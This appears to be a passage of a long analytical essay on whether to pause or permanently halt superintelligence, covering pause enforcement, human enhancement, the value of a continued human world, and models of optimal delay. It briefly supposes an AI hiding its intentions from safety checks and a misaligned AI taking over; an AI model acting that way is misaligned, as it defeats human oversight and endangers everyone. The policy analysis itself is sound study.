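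DaystarEld complained that Bostrom's paper does not mention preserving people who die so that they might be revived later. Preservation could change Bostrom's results, because people who died during a delay might still benefit from superintelligence. Suppose everyone who died were preserved, and each had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch. If the risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest model rises from 8.8 years to about 14, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 24%.

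Another reader thought preservation made some of Bostrom's results absurd, in particular his advice to launch at once when the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. The objection holds if preserved people have more than about a 47% chance of revival, because waiting centuries for a nearly safe launch is then better than launching at once. At the doctors' estimate of 25%, launching at once is still better in the model.

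All these figures assume that everyone is preserved well, which is far from true today. Hospitals could start preserving people within the lifetime of most people now alive, but nobody knows whether revival will ever be possible, and it might require the superintelligence that the halt postpones. So preservation is mainly an argument for delaying superintelligence, and a poor one for never building it. An elderly person who expects preservation to fail still has just as much reason to want superintelligence launched early.

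### Making people more intelligent

The pessimists' plan for producing cleverer researchers is human intelligence amplification, which could be attempted in two main ways. Parents could select or edit embryos, which would affect only children not yet born. Doctors might instead try to enhance adults with gene therapy or devices connected to the brain, but nobody has shown that either can make a healthy adult much more intelligent.

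Embryo enhancement would take decades even if the science moved quickly, because the children would have to grow up first. If a safe method existed today, the first children would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Soares hopes for thirty years, which would leave about four to develop the method. If development took ten years, the first children would turn 25 in 2062. At Bostrom's death rate, about 41% of people now alive would still be living then. Embryo enhancement could therefore benefit today's young people within their lifetimes, but would come too late for most people who are already old.

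Raising human intelligence might also make AI more dangerous, since some of the cleverer people would work on building it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that it would lower the risk overall. He starts with a reversal test, which checks whether people object to a change only because they prefer things as they are. He says that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk and that the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help.

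The first step of this argument is doubtful. A species too dull to invent computers would be in no danger from AI, so less intelligence could lower this particular risk. Benson-Tilsen admits that the test is not a proof, and he has better arguments:

- **Good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones.** It is much easier to make nuclear material melt down than to draw useful power from it. This matters most for problems such as alignment, where people may get only one attempt.
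- **Abundance weakens the motive to build AI.** If millions of gifted people were already curing cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to gamble on a machine that might do it.
- **Cleverer developers might see the danger.** They would find it easier to work out where their research was leading, and other clever people would find it easier to shame them out of it.

The argument about understanding is the strongest, because it explains why intelligence might help safety more than it helps reckless development. The claim about developers depends on the danger being obvious to anyone clever enough, which the optimists deny. Benson-Tilsen concedes that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, and he leaves a full answer to the opposing arguments for later. Enhanced people might also be quicker to reach the partial understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which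 is enough to make AI more efficient but not to align it.

### Why narrow AI is hard to separate from general AI

All this assumes that governments could halt general AI without also halting narrow AI. To do that, they would need a rule that inspectors could apply before a dangerous system existed. Barnett's essay defines AI as advanced if it can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. That definition is clear enough, but nobody can check whether a system meets it until the system has been trained.

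A limit on computing power is easier to check in advance, but it is based on size instead of generality. It could block a very large model of human cells and permit a small general model that used a better algorithm. A ban on research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues also want, would create a similar problem, since the same mathematical advance can improve both a model of proteins and a model that writes computer programs.

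Governments could instead regulate by purpose and permit medical AI, for example. But a laboratory could describe a general system as a medical one, and many useful medical tasks, such as reading research and planning experiments, require broad abilities. Narrow systems can also be dangerous if they help people design viruses. Exemptions for narrow AI are therefore likely to be either too loose to enforce or so strict that they block some of the medicine they should protect. Nobody has tried such a system worldwide, so we can only guess how much it would block.

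Nuclear technology is a partial precedent. One of Barnett's readers noted that a country can give up testing bombs and still build power stations. Nuclear regulators can measure physical quantities, such as uranium enrichment, but AI has no equally clear measure. Barnett's example of nuclear power suggests that a technology can stagnate even when it is legal. Americans can legally build nuclear plants, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

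### How a pause could become indefinite

In the same essay, Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance that governments will legally restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date, delaying its spread by more than ten years. His estimate includes restrictions that are eventually lifted. The thirty-year halt that Soares hopes for would fit this description, so part of what Barnett presents as a danger is what the pessimists want.

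Barnett points out that some moratoriums on technology ended quickly. Scientists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them. He also counts the 2014 American pause on research that makes pathogens more dangerous among these. Other moratoriums lasted. A 1958 pause in above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to the human genome show no sign of ending. In 2011 Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and then phased out all nuclear power.

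The long-standing ban on heritable genetic changes complicates Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal. If their enhanced researchers are to come from edited embryos, governments must lift that ban before the researchers can make it safe to lift the one on superintelligence. Selecting among unedited embryos would avoid the genetic ban, but would probably produce smaller gains.

The other precedents are less similar. Countries gave up little of economic value when they banned cloning, and they could continue nuclear tests underground. The rewards from AI would put much more pressure on governments to lift a ban. Germany did give up a valuable technology, but it could buy energy elsewhere, while there might be no substitute for superintelligence.

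Barnett also expects extensions if companies must prove that an AI is safe. He doubts they could do so within decades, because a system might hide its intentions. Governments might also hesitate to end a long pause because they fear a sudden leap in AI. Bostrom compares this hesitation to that of a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks that competition would usually prevent endless delay, but that a single dominant power or an international body might keep extending the pause.

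Several readers replied to Barnett that they wanted something more flexible. One would ban only systems that nobody could show to be safe, and allow others as the evidence improved. Barnett said he did not object to good rules of that kind, but that a moratorium ordinarily means building nothing until it ends. Another reader agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal but thought campaigning for a pause had other benefits. A third thought decades of waiting would be worthwhile even if they gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. Waiting that long might be worthwhile for somebody who thinks the present danger is very high and the world outside AI is stable.

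How a pause is designed also affects how likely it is to become indefinite. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. He also describes a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. The agreement would lapse unless both governments renewed it, whereas the ban in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would continue by default.

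A pause could also fail without officially ending. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 conversation with a supporter of a pause, the researcher antra predicts that developers would start to break the rules within three or four years. Weapons of mass destruction are useful mainly as a threat that others know about, antra argues, while a secret AI is useful every day. antra also thinks politics would make the restrictions almost impossible to lift. If both predictions are right, the law would hold back medical companies and honest researchers while secret projects went ahead.

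The supporter answered with a gradual plan in which governments would approve new models from 2026, slow work on capabilities by treaty from 2028, spread existing systems through the economy until 2035, and then move slowly towards superintelligence. antra objected that too many steps would have to go right. The conversation made the supporter more cautious about pauses, but it contains opinions rather than evidence for the figure of three or four years. antra also accepts some futures in which humans lose control, so failure to regulate AI alarms antra less than it alarms most people.

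### What kind of world could enforce a halt

Barnett doubts that today's governments could sustain a pause for long. They cannot even get rid of tax havens, because any country that offers low taxes attracts money from the others. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. He also expects enforcement to get harder as computing gets cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive might lose its effect in about a decade. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he says this is uncertain.

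Such a state could do lasting damage even if it eventually allowed AI. Barnett notes that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and thinks habits of distrust might similarly outlast a pause. One of his readers answered that governments would abandon the pause before they accepted worldwide totalitarianism. If the reader is right, a police state is less likely because the pause is less likely to last. Barnett also acknowledges a decent argument that AI itself helps totalitarian governments. If it does, a halt would remove one threat to freedom, but enforcing the halt would create another.

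A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without creating a totalitarian world, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. This is a good answer for the early years of a halt, because inspectors can count large buildings full of chips without watching what ordinary people do. If ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, inspectors would have to watch those computers, and perhaps the people who design algorithms. So a ten-year halt could be compatible with a free society even if a century-long one was not.

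A world that managed to halt AI might also be safer in other ways, because rival powers that can agree on a halt, inspect each other's data centres and keep their promises are probably better than most at avoiding war. This claim seems to have attracted little study. Suppose that one possible future in five is cooperative, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, and that the rest have a risk of 0.3% a year. Suppose also that a halt succeeds in half of the cooperative futures and one in twenty of the others. The average risk is then 0.26% a year across all futures, but about 0.16% across those with a successful halt.

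These numbers are invented, but they show why ordinary estimates of background risk could be too high for a world that has agreed to stop. A halt would mostly succeed where governments already cooperated, so the risk could be lower even if the halt did nothing to reduce it. The argument does not apply if one power imposed the halt by threatening to bomb everyone else. A successful halt would then show that the power was strong, and resentment of the halt might raise the risk of war.

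Bostrom adds that a pause could cause a recession and make people gloomier about the future, so that they fight harder over what they have. The world did prosper before it had advanced AI, as one reader replied, but an economy that has invested heavily in the expectation of better AI could still suffer, at least temporarily, if governments forbade it.

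## Whether a continued human world is worth preserving

Suppose that a halt holds, no other catastrophe ends civilisation, and prosperity lasts. Whether the resulting future would be good still depends partly on how well lives go now and partly on what else humanity could have had.

### How people's lives are going

An estimated 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Such deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000, but the decline has slowed by over 60% since 2015. Cheap, proven treatments could prevent most of these deaths, so the world could become much better without any new inventions.

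Extreme poverty has followed a similar course. It is usually defined as living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview puts the number of extremely poor people at 811 million in 2026, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990, or from about 43% of the population to 10%. But the share has dropped by only three percentage points since 2015, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*, and at that pace extreme poverty would last almost another forty years. Even this may be optimistic. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, points out that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, and blames conflict and weak governance for much of the rise.

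The number of people counted as poor also depends on the poverty line used. At $8.30 a day, a line meant for middle-income countries, 3.7 billion people were poor in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025). The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* criticises the Bank's method and notes that the 2005 update of the line added 400 million people to the total. Poverty has been declining for a long time, but the "one in ten" figure counts only the very poorest people.

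Gallup also asks people in more than 140 countries to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible (Fox LA, *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks*, 2026). In the 2025 rankings, national averages ran from about 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.7 in Finland. Gallup reports that in 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 now rate their lives higher than the same age group did in 2006–2010. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, however, their ratings have fallen by an average of 0.86 points. These are rich countries that adopted new technology early, so greater wealth and better technology evidently do not guarantee that people will rate their lives higher.

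The ladder has no rung that marks where life stops being worth living. A country with an average of 5.5 is doing well if that point is at 2, but is barely above it if the point is at 5. The answers also depend on what people can imagine. Someone who thought a healthy life of a thousand years was possible might put a good life of eighty years on a low rung. The surveys can therefore show that Finns are more satisfied than Afghans, but not how the best present lives compare with the ones Bostrom hopes for.

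Together, the three measures suggest that most people's lives have improved over a generation and that some of the improvement is now slowing. They support the modest claim that a continued human world would contain a great deal worth having, though they cover only humans.

### Counting animals

According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most are chickens. Farmers usually raise meat chickens in crowded sheds and kill them at about six weeks old. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

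About 30 billion farmed land animals are alive at any time, compared with 8.3 billion people. Suppose the average person's year is good and the average farmed animal's year is bad. Simply adding up all these years gives a negative total if an animal's year is more than 28% as bad as a person's year is good (8.3 / 30 ≈ 0.28). Including farmed fish, with a rough guess of 100 billion alive at once, lowers the break-even point to about 6%.

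Nobody knows how much animal welfare should count relative to human welfare, yet whether total welfare is positive or negative depends on it. A chicken may feel much less than a person, some cattle on pasture may have good lives, and many people reject adding up welfare across species at all. Human and animal welfare may also move in opposite directions, because people who escape poverty usually eat more meat. Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones, and nobody knows whether their lives are good on balance.

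If the total is negative, the baseline is worse than an empty world on this way of counting. That doesn't mean people should risk extinction to end factory farming, because they could end it with laws, or with meat grown from cells, and keep the good human lives. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might also create more suffering than it ended. But anyone who calls the baseline good has to say whether that judgement includes animals and, if so, whether it assumes that farming will change.

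### A future of ordinary human lives

H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people cannot accept the human condition as it was before smarter-than-human AI seemed possible. H.F. described a future of more than 10,000 years in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species, nobody builds general AI, and everyone still dies within about a century of birth. Most people H.F. had discussed it with thought this future undesirable, and Yudkowsky would not accept it either. H.F. later stopped believing that a permanent halt to technological progress was realistic, but that does not settle whether such a future would be desirable.

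The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to value humanity's continuation even if human life never improves. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In another version, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler thinks many activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher would have little reason to start work on a cure that might take fifty years, and he suspects art, scholarship and even some ordinary pleasures would lose much of their appeal.

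We all know that we will die, and we still find plenty worth doing. We would find much less worth doing if we knew that humanity was about to end. He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of strangers who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

This weakens Bostrom's reply that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In that baseline, people die one by one, and others carry on what they cared about. A failed launch would kill the same people at a different time, but it would also undermine the point of what they had been doing, because nobody would be left to continue it.

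Scheffler's argument relies on how he expects people would feel, and some might react differently. It also supports a shorter future than H.F. wants. Most people know that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and are not demoralised by it, so their projects seem to need successors for some centuries rather than millions of years. Those successors could live very different lives from ours, as long as they cared about enough of the same things. If superintelligence went well, it could preserve those shared concerns, although researchers might feel a loss if it quickly finished their life's work.

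### Cohen's defence of existing value

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher better known as a Marxist, goes further in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Among the grounds for this bias, he distinguishes what a thing means to particular people from its value as the particular thing it is. He adds that we should accept some things as given, without trying to reshape them.

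Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the biblical story of Job as an example. God lets Satan kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children were slightly better in every way, Job would have reason to regret the exchange. Cohen thinks something similar is true of statues, colleges and traditions. Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated it as only a container for beauty.

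The bias is not absolute. As Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, reconstructs it, y should replace x only if

V(y) − V(x) > Δ(x),

where V is the ordinary value of a thing and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for being the particular thing that already exists. For the human world, x is the baseline and y is the future after a successful launch. If that future would be only somewhat better, Cohen's principle could justify refusing it even at no risk. If it would be vastly better, the principle might not be enough. Cohen leaves the size of Δ open, so it cannot settle the matter alone.

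It is also hard to say what the principle would preserve. Bader explains that Cohen cares about what will exist whichever option we choose, so the principle gives no reason to regret that one thing replaces another when the replacement is inevitable. Over H.F.'s ten thousand years, nearly every present language, city and custom would probably disappear even without AI. A conservative can object to losing humanity itself, or a tradition that would otherwise have lasted, but not to losing a way of life that would have vanished anyway.

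The principle can even count against the baseline. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) describes a rival version, on which we have reason to preserve a thing worth caring about when its survival is good for it. People are the clearest example. The reason Job should not accept replacement children is also a reason to keep living people alive, and in the baseline they die of old age and new people replace them. A conservative who accepts this replacement must think that the human world deserves protection in some way that its individual members do not.

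Bader also objects that if existing good things deserve extra weight, perhaps existing bad things deserve extra hostility, so that we should replace them even with something slightly worse. A series of such replacements could end in misery. If existing bad things don't deserve extra hostility, Cohen needs to explain why they differ from good things. Nebel answers that, in ordinary cases, conservatism gives no reason to keep things as they are when doing so preserves injustice and harm. For example, having existed for decades does not help justify factory farms.

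Other philosophers doubt that we need Cohen's principle at all:

- **History.** Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who only wants the best outcome can still count historical significance as valuable. The old statue may simply be worth more than the new one.
- **Competing explanations of the cases.** *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) contains an argument that our judgements about Cohen's own examples do not favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, though a different example may do so for people who share his attitude.
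- **Attachment.** Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things in their lives and suffer when they lose them, which gives a reason to favour those things over replacements that nobody is attached to yet.

If Quigley is right, the reason to preserve the human world is strong for people now alive and weaker for their descendants, who would grow attached to whatever world they were born into. That would be a better argument for changing the human world slowly than for never changing it.

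### What an ordinary future would forgo

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the fact that stars are shining on empty space. It considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars and by one estimate could support 10²³ people with bodies like ours. If a life lasts about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If minds ran on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

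H.F.'s future looks tiny by comparison. A hundred million births a year for 10,000 years would add up to a trillion lives. The settled supercluster would produce as many in a hundredth of a second, even without computer minds.

Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to maximise total happiness should accept a delay if it makes extinction less likely. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes everything. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His argument therefore counts strongly against permanent relinquishment, but it strongly supports delay, provided that humanity survives the wait and settles space afterwards.

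All this assumes that it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never exist. Nebel notes that many philosophers deny that existing can be better for a person than never existing. On their view, the trillions of people who would never exist lose nothing. Someone can accept this and still think that a future confined to Earth would miss great achievements, but the enormous number of possible people would no longer support the case.

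A commenter replying to H.F. pointed out that large future populations can also dominate on a person-affecting view if those people will exist whatever we decide, because their interests would then count like ours. But a launch could prevent most of the people in Bostrom's calculation from existing, so this point does not apply to them.

### Whether continuation is itself bad

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks that it would be better if humanity died out. His pessimism is about life, not about AI. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because pleasure and pain are not symmetrical:

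1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Benatar argues that if a person had never existed, the absence of her pain would have been good, but the absence of her pleasure would not have been bad. Because a person who exists has both pain and pleasure, he concludes that never existing has an advantage and no disadvantage, however happy the life would have been.

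Defenders of the third and fourth claims usually argue that these claims explain common judgements. We think it wrong to create a child who would live in agony, but not wrong to decline to create a happy one, and nobody grieves for the happy inhabitants that an empty planet lacks. The third claim is the weak point, because if the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody misses it, the absence of pain may be merely "not bad" when nobody is relieved. Existing would then have both an advantage and a disadvantage, and whether it is a harm would depend on how the life goes.

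Benatar replies that nearly all lives are much worse than people believe, because people remember the good parts, adapt to hardship and compare themselves with others who are equally badly off. These biases are real and are good reasons to read surveys of life satisfaction with care. But people's judgments of their own lives are still evidence, and it would take strong evidence to show that billions of people are wrong about whether their lives are good, and not just about how good they are.

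Even if Benatar were right, his view would not support building superintelligence. He distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, and would prefer humanity to end because people stop having children, not because something kills them. His argument makes a long baseline bad because it creates new lives, and he would regard the 10¹⁴ new lives a second in Bostrom's best outcome as a catastrophe for the same reason.

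### The reversal test

People who say that the present is good enough may simply be used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define "status quo bias" as an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one, and cite many experiments that suggest it is common. Researchers once asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60% chose the combination they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

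They devised the reversal test to find this bias in moral arguments. It works like this:

1. Somebody claims that raising some quantity, such as human intelligence or the length of life, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering the same quantity would be bad too.
3. If it would, the objector must explain why the present level is better than those on either side.
4. If the objector has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

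The reasoning is that if a quantity can take many values, only a few of them will be peaks, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

H.F.'s future, in which people live for at most about a hundred years, does badly on this test. If that is the right limit, a limit of seventy would presumably be worse, and so would a limit of 130. Bostrom and Ord found the same pattern in a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but said it would not want to shorten lives to their length a century earlier. It did not explain why the present length was about right.

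A second version, the double reversal test, is harder to rebut. Suppose pollution is about to shorten everybody's life, and a safe treatment that slows ageing would exactly offset the loss. Most people would take the treatment. Years later the pollution clears, so people will live longer than they ever did. Hardly anybody would take up smoking to keep their lives at the old length. But people who welcome longer lives then should also welcome the treatment in a world that was never polluted.

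The simple test applies to technology as a whole. In 1900 there were no nuclear weapons and nobody could engineer a virus, so humanity was probably less likely to destroy itself. But few people would give up antibiotics, insulin treatment and air travel to get that safety back. If they would not accept less technology in exchange for less danger, they need a reason to refuse more technology because it brings more danger, since it would be odd if the balance were exactly right in 2026.

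Pessimists about AI can answer that they want more of most technologies, including medicine and human intelligence enhancement, and object only to AI. Some would gladly accept AI less capable than today's, since that would leave more time to work on safety. Someone who opposes a change in one direction can pass the reversal test if they would welcome a change in the other. Bostrom and Ord allow this for the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits and seems to think they already have too much.

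The test is also weaker for large changes, as its inventors say in a footnote, because a large change could easily overshoot an optimum, which a small one is unlikely to do. This limitation applies to superintelligence, which would be about as large a change as one can imagine.

### Transition costs, irreversible loss and forgone gains

A change can be a mistake even if it leads to something better. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which is better than American measures but might not be worth the disruption of switching. They answer that such disruption is usually small compared with the benefits of making people more intelligent, because it happens only once and the benefits are permanent. This answer fails if the transition kills everyone, since nobody would be left to benefit. Their examples assume a medically safe treatment, whereas the pessimists say superintelligence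 is not safe.

The two authors also point out that uncertainty includes unexpectedly good results. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. This is a good reply to someone who counts only the dangers, but the two cases differ in who benefits. A tribe that made itself more intelligent would still be there to enjoy the benefits, whereas developers of superintelligence would be making a different being and hoping that it cared about them.

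The case for caution is also stronger because humanity can delay building superintelligence and still build it later, but it cannot recover from a launch that kills everyone. This is a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both options open and may bring better information, but not a reason for a permanent ban, which would also close off an option for good.

The last reply is that losing something is worse than failing to gain something equally good. Bostrom and Ord treat this attitude as a source of bias and cite an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When researchers described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% did. The outcomes were identical, so at least some subjects were responding to the wording.

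Nebel accepts that people are often biased in this way but denies that they always are. If Cohen is right, we have a reason to preserve an existing good that we don't have to create a merely possible one, and loss aversion can be a correct response to that reason. Nebel says this only partly helps opponents of enhancement, because the reasons for a change may still be stronger. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) also argues that objectors can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

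The distinction between loss and forgone gain fits the impersonal argument fairly well. Extinction would destroy existing humanity, while relinquishment would forgo galaxies full of future people. The distinction is much less clear for people now alive. If superintelligence could have cured a woman who dies of old age at 85, her death can be described as the loss of her life or as a missed chance at a longer one, but what happened to her is the same either way.

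### Which claim the pessimistic case needs

"The baseline is good" can mean three things. It can mean that humanity's continuation without superintelligence is better than its extinction. It can mean that the baseline is worth preserving, in Cohen's sense that we should be reluctant to exchange it even for something better. Or it can mean that the baseline is as good as any alternative, including a superintelligence that goes well.

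Yudkowsky and Soares think that a successful superintelligence would be far better than a world without one, but they argue that an attempt now would almost certainly fail. The pessimistic case therefore doesn't depend on the claim about the best alternative, or on Cohen's principle, which would count against replacing the human world even if the replacement were safe. H.F. needs one of these two claims to defend a future in which humanity turns down safe improvements for ten thousand years.

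The pessimists' argument requires the baseline to be better than nothing by a sufficient margin, which grows as the chance of a successful launch rises. For someone who thinks a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, the required margin is small if a continued human world and the future after a successful launch are of roughly comparable value. It becomes enormous if a successful launch would lead to Bostrom's colonized supercluster and the halt is permanent. This gives the pessimists another reason to insist on delay, which keeps most of that future within reach.

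Present evidence gives fairly good support to the claim that a continued human world is better than nothing, if only people count. Most people seem to value their lives, and fewer parents now lose a child. With animals included, the claim depends on how much chickens suffer and on whether people keep farming as they do now.

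## How much the conclusion depends on the baseline

To justify a halt, a continued human world has to be better than the gamble on superintelligence, not just better than extinction. Bostrom uses a life-expectancy model to make that comparison for people alive today. On the impersonal view, which counts the whole future, the result depends on whether the alternative to building superintelligence now is building it later or never building it.

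### Never against now

Count a good future with superintelligence as 1, a catastrophe as 0, and a future in which nobody ever builds it as v. With a transition risk of p, relinquishment is better when

v > 1 − p.

Someone who puts p at 20% can support relinquishment only if a world without superintelligence has more than 80% of the value of a good future with it. If p is 95%, that threshold falls to 5%. Two people could therefore agree that v is one half and still disagree about a permanent ban because their estimates of p differ.

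The value of v depends on whether humanity would survive without superintelligence, and on how good its future would be if it did. If the background risk never fell, extinction would eventually be certain. At 9% a century, the total of Ord's estimates for causes other than AI, humanity would last about 1,060 years on average. But if the yearly risk fell by 1% each year, the total risk over all time would equal that of a single century at today's rate, and humanity would have a 91% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk started at Alexander's 50% a century and fell at the same rate, the chance would be 50%.

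If humanity has a 91% chance of surviving without superintelligence, someone who puts p at 20% should prefer relinquishment as long as the surviving world would be at least 88% as good as one with a successful superintelligence. If the chance is 50%, the same person should prefer to build unless the surviving world would be at least 1.6 times as good. For someone who puts p at 95%, the thresholds for preferring relinquishment are only 5.5% in the first case and 10% in the second.

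Even those low figures cannot be reached if value depends on the number of lives and only superintelligence could take people to other galaxies. Building superintelligence would then be better even if the risk were 99%. Pessimists who count possible people in this way must either believe that humanity could settle space without superintelligence or, like Yudkowsky and Soares, reject relinquishment.

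So far a catastrophe has counted as zero. If a world under the control of a misaligned AI had value c, relinquishment would be better when

v > 1 − p + pc.

After a takeover, the AI might leave people a comfortable corner of the Earth or have worthwhile experiences itself. If c were 0.3 instead of 0, the baseline would have to be worth 0.86 instead of 0.8 for someone who puts p at 20%, but 0.335 instead of 0.05 for someone who puts it at 95%. This assumption matters more for pessimists because they think a takeover is the most likely result.

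If the takeover were worse than nothing, for example because it brought lasting misery, c would be negative. Relinquishment could then be right even if humanity were otherwise certain to die out. At a 95% risk, the takeover would only have to be a nineteenth as bad as a good future is good, while at a 20% risk it would have to be four times as bad.

### Later against now

Most pessimists want delay. Let h be the background risk per year and p(T) the transition risk after a wait of T years. Waiting is better when

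e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)) > 1 − p.

The first factor is the chance that civilisation survives the wait. The baseline matters here only because it affects that chance. How pleasant life is during those years can be ignored, because a few decades count for almost nothing compared with the whole future.

For someone who puts the transition risk at 20% today and the background risk at 9% a century, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it cuts the transition risk to about 19%. If the background risk is 50% a century, the wait has to cut the transition risk to about 14%. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for longer waits and for a starting transition risk of 95%.

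| Length of wait | From 20%, background risk 9% a century | From 20%, background risk 50% a century | From 95%, background risk 9% a century | From 95%, background risk 50% a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19.2% | 14.3% | 94.95% | 94.6% |
| 30 years | 17.7% | 1.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| 100 years | 12.1% | Never worthwhile | 94.5% | 90% |
| 300 years | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 93.4% | 60% |

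If the risk from AI starts at 95%, a thirty-year halt that lowered it only to 93% would be worthwhile at either level of background risk. If it starts at 20%, the baseline matters a great deal. The same halt would then have to produce only a modest reduction in AI risk if the world is as safe as Ord thinks, but an almost complete solution to alignment if the world is as dangerous as Alexander's figure implies.

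That figure is too harsh for this purpose, because the formula treats even a decline like Venezuela's as the loss of everything. If only half of the yearly risk were of permanent loss, a ten-year wait would have to cut the transition risk from 20% to about 17%. Alexander also expects a slow decline, so the danger in the first ten years should be smaller than a constant rate suggests.

Even perfect safety is worth only a limited wait. If p is 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider enough to justify a worldwide halt, waiting more than about 112 years can't be worthwhile at the lower background risk, or more than about 15 years at the higher one. Their claim is reasonable for a short halt in either case, but a halt lasting generations is justified only if the background risk is fairly low.

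### When to stop waiting

Suppose that transition risk falls at a continuous rate r. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about r × p, and exposes the chance of success that humanity already has, 1 − p, to the background risk h. These balance when

p = h / (h + r).

This is Binder's stopping rule, written as a level of transition risk. The next table applies it with r at 10% a year.

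| Transition risk today | Background risk per century | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay | Chance of success after that delay | Chance of success today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.9% | 31 years | 96% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 6.5% | 11 years | 86% | 80% |
| 95% | 9% | 0.9% | 46 years | 95% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 6.5% | 27 years | 78% | 5% |

With safety progress this fast, a more dangerous baseline brings the best launch date forward by about twenty years, whether the starting risk is 20% or 95%. Waiting is still better than launching today in all of these cases.

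The baseline matters more when transition risk falls more slowly. If transition risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year, the best policy is to wait 84 years at the lower background risk and to launch today at the higher one. If it starts at 95%, the best delays are 240 years and 84 years, respectively.

Some wait is worthwhile whenever the rate of safety progress, r, is greater than h × (1 − p) / p. The table gives this minimum rate.

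| Transition risk today | Background risk 9% a century | Background risk 50% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% a year | 13% a year |
| 20% | 0.4% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 50% | 0.09% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 95% | 0.005% a year | 0.04% a year |

The baseline objection is therefore strongest against people who think AI is moderately dangerous and still want a long halt. Someone who puts the transition risk at 5% and accepts the grim baseline should launch unless safety research is progressing very fast. If they put the risk at 95%, they should wait whichever baseline they accept, as long as waiting helps at all.

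The stopping rule also gives governments an incentive to launch dangerously early. A government that feared conquest might put the yearly risk of its own destruction at 2%, and would then be willing to launch at a transition risk of about 17%. If the transition risk were 25% and somebody published a technique that cut it to 15%, the government might launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was far lower.

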